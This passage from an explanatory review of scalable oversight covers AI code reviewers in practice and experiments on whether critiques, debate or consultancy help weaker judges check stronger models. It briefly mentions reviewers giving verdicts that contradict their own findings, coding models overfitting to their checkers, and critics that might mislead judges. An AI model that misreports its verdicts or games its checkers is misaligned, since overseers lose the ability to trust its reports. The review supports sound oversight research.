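| No new judgements (starting point) | 71.0 |
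| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The above, with model-written notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Full procedure, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three datasets scored within 0.6 points of one another. Differences in the data are therefore unlikely to explain the 3.2-point gain from the full procedure, but the 0.4-point gain from unaided judgements could be noise.

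This supports the assumption that assisted judgements make better training data, but the assistance went well beyond critiques. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a model run code to see whether it worked. They also followed detailed rules for each kind of task. Liu and colleagues did not separate the effects of these measures, and for this comparison they tested only the reward models, not language models trained with them.

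## What has happened since AI reviewers entered everyday software work?

CriticGPT reviewed short programs in an experiment, but AI review has since become routine. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add or remove, and colleagues review it before merging it into the shared code. An AI reviewer now often reads it too, and an AI agent may have written it. OpenAI's reviewer is part of Codex, its coding agent. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, according to Trębacz and colleagues, who trained it.

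### When is a comment worth making?

Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the code around them. This is fast, but many bugs depend on code elsewhere. Suppose a change makes a function return nothing, instead of an empty list, when a customer has no orders. The new lines look fine, but a report in another file loops over the result and now crashes. A reviewer with access to the whole repository (all the project's files) can find every place that uses the function. If it can also run code, it can confirm the crash before it comments.

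Trębacz and colleagues had people rate AI comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it made many important comments but also raised many false alarms. When it could also access the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

The reviewer still has to decide which suspicions to report. OpenAI's rule is to make comments for which this quantity is as high as possible:

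P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would take an hour to track down later, a developer needs five minutes to check the reviewer's comment about it, and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes. If the reviewer estimates an 80% chance that the bug is real, the comment saves an average of 0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 41 minutes. At 10%, the result is 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, so the reviewer should not post the comment. But if the same unlikely bug would take ten hours to track down, the comment saves an average of 46 minutes. A correct comment can also waste time, for example by pointing out a spelling mistake in a note that nobody will read.

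Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that wastes their time. The trade-off is different for a checker used in training, because nobody reads its warnings and a false alarm only lowers the reward for one attempt. If checking takes no time and a false alarm is as bad as losing one minute, a 10% chance of a bug that would waste an hour is worth reporting, with an expected net saving of 5.1 minutes (6 − 0.9).

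The training checker can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the author intended. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the two as separate systems. They warn that a coding model trained too hard to pass its checker might learn to write in an overcautious or stylised way that frustrates users.

### Why "acted on" does not measure missed bugs

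OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Developers evidently find many of the comments useful, but these percentages do not measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

Suppose the AI reviewer makes 50 comments on a group of pull requests, and authors act on 23 of them, or 46%. If each of those 23 comments leads to the repair of a different bug, code that started with 30 bugs still has 7, and code that started with 200 still has 177, though the rate is 46% in both cases. The 64% of Codex-written pull requests that receive no comment may be free of bugs, or they may contain bugs that the reviewer missed.

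The rate is also an imperfect measure of whether the comments are right. An author may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer, or ignore a correct warning. Authors often use Codex to help them respond to comments, so their responses may partly reflect a model's judgement.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on known bugs, which an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the computation that Codex had used to write the change, the reviewer found a large share of the severe bugs. This supports the assumption that checking can be easier than doing. But the reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and that share fell faster for Codex-written code when the researchers limited the reviewer's computation. The test could not count bugs that the earlier model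 had missed.

### Reviewing patches that pass the tests

Counting the bugs a reviewer misses requires knowing whether each change is correct, including the changes the reviewer accepts. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) selected 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems reported in open-source software. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong and 35 were correct, based on stronger tests and a later recheck of every label.

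Three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. They could read the repository and run their own tests, but had no internet access and could not see the official fix.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Wrong share of accepted patches, if 16.7% of incoming ones are wrong |
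|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 67% | 6% | 12.5% |
| Opus, medium | 47% | 6% | 9.1% |
| Opus, high | 45% | 6% | 8.8% |
| Sonnet, low | 65% | 6% | 12.2% |
| Sonnet, medium | 60% | 9% | 11.6% |
| Sonnet, high | 49% | 9% | 9.7% |
| Haiku, low | 78% | 6% | 14.3% |
| Haiku, medium | 64% | 20% | 13.8% |
| Haiku, high | 51% | 11% | 10.3% |

The last column matters most to a team that merges whatever the reviewer accepts. Shen and colleagues found that 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests fail the stronger tests. Out of 1,000 such patches, 167 would be wrong and 833 correct. Opus at high effort, the best reviewer in the experiment, would accept about 76 of the wrong patches and 785 of the correct ones. About 8.8% of the 861 accepted patches would then be wrong, roughly half the original error rate. At low effort, between 12% and 14% of accepted patches would be wrong.

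Some of these mistakes may not be mistakes, because the stronger tests derive from the official fix and sometimes check behaviour that the original problem report never asked for. Shen and colleagues also used Opus 5.5 to classify the tests. It judged that the report did not require the tested behaviour for 32 of the 55 wrong patches and clearly required it for only 6. At high effort, Opus accepted 17 of the 32 but only 1 of the 6. Without the 32 doubtful cases, it accepted 8 of 23 wrong patches, or 35%. No person checked Opus's classification, so the true error rate is hard to determine.

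In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had described the defect that the test checked. It may have judged, perhaps correctly, that the tested behaviour was not required, or it may have given a verdict that did not reflect its findings, as some models did with the impossible mechanics problems.

Opus had probably seen many of the official fixes in training. Given only the problem reports, it reproduced 67% of the fixes' changed lines, not counting lines that appeared in the reports. Remembering the fixes did not seem to make it a better reviewer. At high effort, it accepted 57% of wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix, and 31% when it could recall only part. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may have accepted patches that resembled the fix it remembered, but the patches for fixes it fully recalled may also have been harder to review.

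Only the Opus part of the experiment was preregistered, and all the patches came from one project. Shen also develops an AI coding tool that has a model review every change, and Zhang works at the same company. The reviews cost an average of 12 cents for Opus at high effort and less than a cent for Haiku. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an average of $15 to $25 for the company's more thorough review service, which might catch more.

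### Finding bugs that people missed

The earlier experiments with CriticGPT could not show whether it would find bugs that human reviewers had overlooked. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this on real projects. They traced bug fixes back to the pull requests that introduced the bugs, then asked the agents to review those pull requests as they stood at the time. Their collection has 1,000 reviews from 98 open-source projects and 800 from private code at a large company.

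The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its five most severe findings in 71.9% of the open-source cases. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. AI review would therefore have caught some bugs even in code that people had already reviewed. Progress was fast, since the best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, had caught only 47.7%.

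The figures do not include false alarms, so they do not show how much time developers would have spent on the other findings. The agents also did much worse on the private code, scoring up to 25.5% lower. More of its bugs depended on knowledge of the wider project, and the models could not have seen this code in training. Agents were less effective on large changes and sometimes trusted misleading descriptions of what a change did. Even Opus 5 ran code in only about a tenth of its steps.

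When asked to explore more, the agents improved detection by up to 5.8%, and the cost rose by 10%. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

### Do the author and the reviewer share blind spots?

A model that reviews its own code may miss a mistake for the same reason it made the mistake in the first place. Zietsman (2026) looked for such blind spots by planting bugs that violated specialised rules. One function calculated an aircraft's reserve fuel but swapped the rules for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. In all five attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the swapped rules as correct and approved the code. OpenAI's model also missed the bug every time, while Google's Gemini caught it every time.

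A different model helps only if it has information the first one lacks. In another function, the bug violated a rule about which medical codes can serve as a patient's main diagnosis, and all four models in the test missed it in every attempt. In an earlier test, Zietsman had accidentally left the rules in the notes describing each function, so Claude could compare the code with the notes. After he removed the rules, Claude missed one of the five bugs every time and another in one of five attempts. Written requirements can thus give a reviewer information that no number of extra reviewers would provide. But Zietsman chose the bugs to test this idea, and each experiment had only five, so the results do not show how often reviewers miss bugs because they lack such information.

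Asking the same model again may add very little. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort, and Opus gave the same verdict every time. Different models disagreed more, but their errors still overlapped. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their errors had been independent, both would have accepted about 13 of the same patches (26 × 28 / 55), but both accepted 21. Some of this overlap may come from patches that were not really wrong, and the two models belong to the same family.

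Models from different companies seem to overlap less in the problems they report. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), 52.2% of all the problems reported by a pair of reviews appeared in both when the same model wrote them, compared with 37% to 46% when different models did. In *LLM Code Reviews*, a self-published comparison, adding a model from a second company raised the share of confirmed defects found from 33.6% to 57.1%, and further models added less.

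*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports similar evidence from a developer's own records of 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude had reviewed it. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug that Claude accepted as real when it checked the finding. But 12 of the 29 came from a single large pull request, and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. There was also no second review by Claude for comparison, so some of the bugs may have been found simply because the code was reviewed again.

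Whether a model benefits from reviewing its own work may depend on how carefully it did the work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), self-review had opposite effects on Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Claude took more than twice as long per task, and the study suggests that it had already caught most of the errors a reviewer could find, while GPT-5.5 had left more to correct. Review can also do harm, as when a reviewer replaced correct code with code that failed the tests.

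### What is left for people to review?

Anthropic's Claude Code team has automated much of its code review. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, a coding agent. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes the process. Before anyone submits a change, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the code without seeing the earlier conversation. After submission, several agents search for bugs in parallel while others vote on each finding, and the change gets a separate security review. Unresolved findings block the change. Another model then estimates the risk and sets the number of required human approvals at zero, one or two.

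The goal is for most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without an increase in failures. People must still approve changes to sensitive parts such as billing, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's, as paddo notes. Anthropic now offers customers a similar arrangement. Its *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a project and where Claude may approve them.

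Agents also do much of the work that follows a review. Osmani (2026) reports in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that an agent on the team commonly fixes a problem found in review before the author returns to it. However, the agents can fail to agree that the work is finished. One change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink. The team also turns every past incident into a test for the reviewer and adopts changes to the reviewer only if they improve its score.

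From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert (undo) fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The falling share is encouraging, but it includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Better coding models could also have lowered it without any improvement in review.

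Code review is also meant to keep people familiar with the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to the team, nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in mind. If a serious bug gets past the automatic checks, the people fixing it may first need to learn how that part of the program works.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company through 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the number of pull requests had roughly tripled but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

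The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer wrote no more comments than before but approved about twice as many changes without comment, though such an approval may still follow a careful reading.

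The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work declined slightly, so there was no sign of a sudden fall in quality. He and colleagues caution that counting reverts misses many defects, including unnoticed bugs and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable setting for AI, with unlimited access to coding tools.

In open-source projects, human review of AI-written changes seems to have increased. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, similar to the rate for human-written ones. But in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written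 code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as the author.

### Does AI help people review better or faster?

The evidence on time is mixed. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), a developer estimated that reviewing AI-written code takes three to four times as long as generating it. He and his colleagues also found that, after adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than the same author's other pull requests that month. These comparisons are about AI-written code and do not test whether using AI to review code makes review faster.

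In late 2024, a company ran an experiment with an AI tool that wrote patches to carry out the corrections reviewers requested. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that showing these patches to reviewers increased the time they spent looking at a change by 5.5%, because they felt responsible for checking the patch too. The extra time disappeared after the company hid the patches from reviewers by default and left them visible to code authors.

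By contrast, *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI review assistant shortened the average review by 23%. This assistant helped with reviews engineers already had to do, while the other tool gave reviewers additional code to check. A shorter review is an improvement only if it catches as many bugs, which the 23% figure does not measure.

Tufano and colleagues ran the controlled study that has measured errors most directly so far. Developers who were given GPT-4's review concentrated on the places it pointed out and found no more of the planted problems than developers without it. According to Yang and colleagues, the automatic reviews did not make the developers more confident either.

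Some developers worry about relying too much on AI reviewers. A respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that colleagues would stop looking for other problems because "the bot would have written it". In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers said they were often worried that relying on AI would make reviews shallower. The paper found that developers had useful strategies for the other severe problems with AI review, such as false alarms, but none for over-reliance. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could mistake a review without comments for a guarantee that the code is safe.

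The effect of over-reliance on the review of AI-written code is still largely unmeasured. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of whether reviewers of such code become tired or defer too readily to automation. The results with GPT-4 may not carry over, because current AI reviewers find far more bugs. A developer who checks only the places an AI reviewer points out might catch more bugs than one working alone, but would be unlikely to catch those the AI misses.

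## Does a weak judge do better with a critique, a debate or a single adviser?

A code reviewer gives the judge a list of possible flaws. A model can also defend an answer, or two models can debate it. How much each method helps depends on what the judge can see and whether the judge can check the models' claims.

### One wrong program, three kinds of help

One programming problem gives a number of nodes, n, and a target, s, and asks for a tree, a structure in which every node except the root hangs from another node. Each node's size is the number of nodes below it plus one for itself, and the sizes must add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the others hang directly from the root. For three nodes, the minimum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

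*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a model-written program for building trees that rejected a target total only if it was less than the number of nodes. With three nodes, the program would therefore try to build trees with totals of 3 and 4, which do not exist. It failed six of its ten hidden tests. A weaker model judging the program traced the three sample inputs from the problem and one trivial case, found that they all worked, and accepted it.

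In consultancy, a single adviser model argues for one answer before the judge. An adviser that wrote the program might defend it by going through the same samples and explaining why its check on s is sufficient. The judge learns more about the program but hears from no model that has looked for faults.

A critic independently examines the program, states whether it agrees with the author, and gives its reasons. Here the critic disagreed because three nodes cannot have a total below 5.

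A debate continues from there, with the author defending the program and the critic attacking it. Each can answer the other's earlier speech before the judge decides. After the debate about the tree program, the judge worked out the minimum itself, tried an input that neither model had used, and rejected the program.

Experiments differ in whether the models choose their own sides. If researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, a judge who believes everything it says scores 50%. If the consultant argues for the answer it thinks is right, and is right 80% of the time, the same judge scores 80% but still accepts every wrong answer the consultant offers. Researchers call this second version open consultancy, and it is much harder for debate to beat.

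### When only the debaters can read the text

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, mainly as a way to train models. They expected lying convincingly to be harder than refuting a lie. Most early tests used the QuALITY reading questions, with judges who could not read the whole story.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues describe mixed early results on debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument between people did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had success with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4 as the debater. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that debates between models helped both human and model judges. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that when judges in the same experiments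 heard from a single consultant instead, they agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

These successes may have more to do with finding evidence than with judging arguments. For example, if a question asks why a character left the ship, one debater might quote a line in which she says she feared the captain. Once software confirms that the quotation is genuine, the judge may need little skill to use it. A search engine that found the same line might have helped just as much. The judge of the tree program, by contrast, could already see the whole program, and the difficulty was seeing what was wrong with it.

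Kenton and colleagues tested both situations, using 128 questions from each of nine collections. In three collections, the debaters could quote an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for assigned answers over three rounds. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, without the article. It leaves out one collection of questions with images, where debate made no clear difference.

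| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect. One p-value of 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence that debate helps. Every judge did best when it could read the article itself. Extra rounds of debate made no significant difference, and asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy.

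Debate beat consultancy on every kind of question, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant or one of the debaters argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions without one, and 71% of the questions with images.

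Judges tended to agree with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. After a debate, they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one. Overall, they were no more accurate than with open consultancy, and they were less accurate when the article was hidden.

Two judges with the same accuracy can accept different numbers of wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. A judge who always agrees with it is correct 84 times and accepts all 16 wrong answers. If a debate leads the judge to reject eight of the wrong answers and eight of the right ones, the judge is still correct 84 times (76 + 8) but has half as many false positives, and so would reward fewer mistakes in training.

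### What makes a critic useful?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tested newer models on tasks where nothing was hidden. It used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a model has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model wrote the answer and played both author and critic, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic could agree or disagree with the author. The consultant defended its own answer, which is the harder kind of consultancy for debate to beat. The gains below are in points of macro-F1, which weights "right" and "wrong" verdicts equally.

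| Task | Author and critic | Judge | Debate compared with consultancy | One critique compared with the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +2.3 |

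Debate clearly helped the first three pairs. A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the first gain to 7.3 points, so the researchers give the range as 7 to 16 points. The small differences for the last two pairs could be due to chance, though the experiment could have missed a real gain of up to about three to five points.

Debate helped mainly by reducing false positives. Going by the published counts, the first three judges accepted about 61%, 49% and 70% of wrong answers under consultancy, and about 33%, 22% and 47% after a debate. They rejected few right answers in either case. The drop in false positives is large, but the Claude judge still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers after a debate.

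The researchers concluded that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the last two pairs, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judges did less checking of their own when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge had checked the answer itself in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31% after a debate. The first three judges did so at least 88% of the time in both set-ups.

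In one gpt-oss debate, the program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic identified this input but misstated what the program would print. The judge then wrote a table of checks that credited the program with a special rule for 0, which the code did not contain, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The benefit of debate depended on whether the critic could check answers better than the judge. A more obvious condition, that the stronger model is better at checking answers than at producing them, did not predict where debate would help. It held in all five pairs, with the stronger model solving 60% to 74% of the problems alone and judging 76% to 91% of answers correctly, yet two of the judges gained nothing.

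In the three successful pairs, judges who saw a critique scored within three points of the critic itself. They had largely adopted the critic's verdicts, including its mistakes. If only accuracy mattered, one could use those verdicts directly. The reason to keep a judge is that the critic is another copy of the model under supervision and may not be trustworthy. These critics were free to give their own opinion, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the judges would cope with a critic that tried to mislead them.

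#### One critique or a full debate?

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict after a single critique as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On the code problems with the larger Qwen models, the critique cost about two cents per problem and the full debate about six. The extra speeches were poor value for labelling answers, but they might still be useful in training, which the researchers did not test.

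The critique helped Claude Opus 4.5 in a different way than it helped the other two judges. This judge rejected about a third of the right answers when it saw only the answer and almost none when it also saw a critique, but with the critique it accepted slightly more of the wrong ones.

Extra computing power does not seem to explain the gains on code. The researchers gave two of the judges a pair of consultants, each of whom wrote and defended a separate answer. One judge did no better than with a single consultant and the other did worse, so a second advocate did not help the way an independent check did.

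The size of the gain did depend on how the researchers instructed the judge. The original prompt told it to distrust the author's defence and to test the program for itself. This sounds sensible, but the smaller Qwen judge sometimes invented bugs. In one case it overruled an author and a critic who both correctly considered a program sound, because of an error that the line above made impossible. These are its macro-F1 scores with each prompt, along with those of a larger judge:

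| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original prompt | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original prompt | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Better judging raised the scores under consultancy but hardly changed the scores after a debate. An experiment can therefore make debate look good by handicapping the consultancy judge. However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because that judge more often gave its verdict in an unreadable format.

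The researchers caution that five pairs are too few for a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. The three successful pairs were also the most capable overall. The rates of checking are based on transcript labels from a single model, Claude Opus, and no person verified them.

A debate experiment also needs reliable ground truth. In the team's earlier debates on BigCodeBench, another collection of programming tasks, the judge's false positive rate was 90%, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, and an automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Some of the programs that judges accepted had been labelled wrong even though they followed the instructions.

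### Do people learn more from a debate?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from people in five experiments. The main result is based on the 92 people who read a debate, and the comparison with consultancy is based on another 80 people.

Each participant chose between two statements about a scientific or technical development. For example, one statement was that in the 1970s the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the other was that it funded research into them and gave up. Participants then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for its assigned statements over three rounds. The numbers of people below are calculated from the published percentages.

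| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58% and 68% | 57% and 73% |

The consultant corrected people about as often as the debate did, but it also talked many people out of the right answer. Debate did better because it misled few people. The consultant also left people more confident without making them more accurate.

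The debate group changed 35% of their wrong answers but only 11% of their right ones. Random guessing the second time would also have raised their score, because they started well below 50%, but people who guess again should change right answers as readily as wrong ones. The improvement is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but modest, since 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could easily be chance with so few people.

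The effect may not extend far beyond the statement under debate. Another 89 people read a debate about one aspect of a topic and then answered a question about a different aspect. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

Combining judgements seemed to help more. The researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate experiment, people who discussed the debate with one another became more confident, but their accuracy stayed at about 62%. High confidence after reading a debate was still a useful sign of accuracy. People who reported at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they gave only 28% of the verdicts.

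#### Model judges

Five commercial models acting as judges were right between 85% and 93% of the time before they read anything, far above the human judges' final score. After reading, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The other three showed no clear change. Three small open models became less accurate, and Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

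Carro and colleagues wanted to leave more room for improvement, so they also instructed the models to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. This brought the models' starting accuracy close to 50%. After a debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed.

Despite the paper's title, some weaker models did correct their judgements. The failures are also hard to interpret, because each model was instructed to answer from an assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been following its assigned role rather than judging badly.

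### Do the two 2026 studies conflict?

Model judges gained a lot from debate in one study and little in the other, but much of the difference could come from what the judges already knew. The commercial models in the study by Carro and colleagues, unlike most people, could answer most of the questions without help, so a debate had little to add. This explanation fits the finding from the code and puzzle experiments that a critic has to be better than the judge, and Carro and colleagues suggest a similar one.

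It does not explain why the small open models got worse as judges, since the debaters presumably knew far more than these models did. Perhaps they could not tell a good argument from a bad one. When Gemma 7B, the weakest judge in the 2024 experiments, could see everything the debaters saw, it also did worse after debates than on its own.

The tasks also differ in how a judge can check claims. A judge can test a claim about a program by tracing an input through the code. Participants who read that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 had no such test, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up, so they must have relied on which side sounded more plausible. That works only if false statements are harder to defend than true ones. Kenton and colleagues note that training for honesty may make current models poor at arguing for the wrong answer, so people might do worse against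 a debater trained to win.

If a critic is free to agree with the author, the judge learns something from the fact that it objects. When researchers assign the sides, one side always objects, so the judge has only the quality of the arguments to go on. Assigned sides also make consultancy easier to beat, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

Neither study varied these factors separately, so it is hard to say how much each one matters. The results are compatible. Debate seems to help judges who lack something the debaters can supply, provided the judges can use it. The results do not support the broader claim that debate helps people and not models.

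### Should the judge see the model's verdict?

A judge in real work often knows which answer the model prefers, and may trust it. Recchia and colleagues studied this with 192 people, who each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model was usually right, and its answer was in fact correct for exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Everyone could then question the model.

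People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% with the model, but the model alone would have scored 75%. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. However, the participants who read the arguments gave probabilities that were further from the truth on average.

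In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer although the model's original answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. Questioning a model can therefore expose its mistakes, but the participants did not do this often enough to beat the model.

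These results make the 2022 sandwiching experiment, in which people with an assistant beat the assistant alone, harder to interpret. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern does not prove that questioning the model was useless. But if the gain came mainly from what people already knew, it will shrink as models get more of those questions right on their own.

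Looking things up does not fully solve the problem. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in those answers even when they were wrong.

#### Evidence without a conclusion

Jain and colleagues tried to separate useful help from undue influence. Their fact-checkers judged sentences written by Gemini while seeing different parts of an AI assistant's output. On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the people's vote. The researchers tested different kinds of help on the 611 sentences where the AI's confidence was 75% or lower, but their main comparison covered only the 280.

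On this harder set, search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised people's accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people scored 79.3% with the quotations and 71.3% without. When it was wrong, the quotations did not lead people towards the AI's mistakes, as they scored 64.0% with them and 61.5% without, a difference that could be chance.

When the assistant also showed its reasoning and verdict, people scored about 86% on the cases it got right. On the cases it got wrong, they did significantly worse than without help, even though the researchers had warned them that the AI's rating could be incorrect. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. Showing the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also led to over-reliance.

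In one version, which resembled a one-round debate, the assistant gave its evidence and reasoning for each side. This neither helped people when the AI was right nor hurt them when the AI was wrong, and Jain and colleagues suspect participants may have ignored it. Unlike the people in the study by Carro and colleagues, these participants could search the web themselves, so they needed the debaters' information less.

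Dividing the work between people and the AI was more successful. When the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and people who were shown quotations voted on the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. This division works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, as it was here.

By a later round, the same pool of fact-checkers had become more skilled, and their individual accuracy on the full set without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences that the AI was unsure about, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the fact-checkers the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than they were on their own.

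## How far ahead of its judge can a model be?

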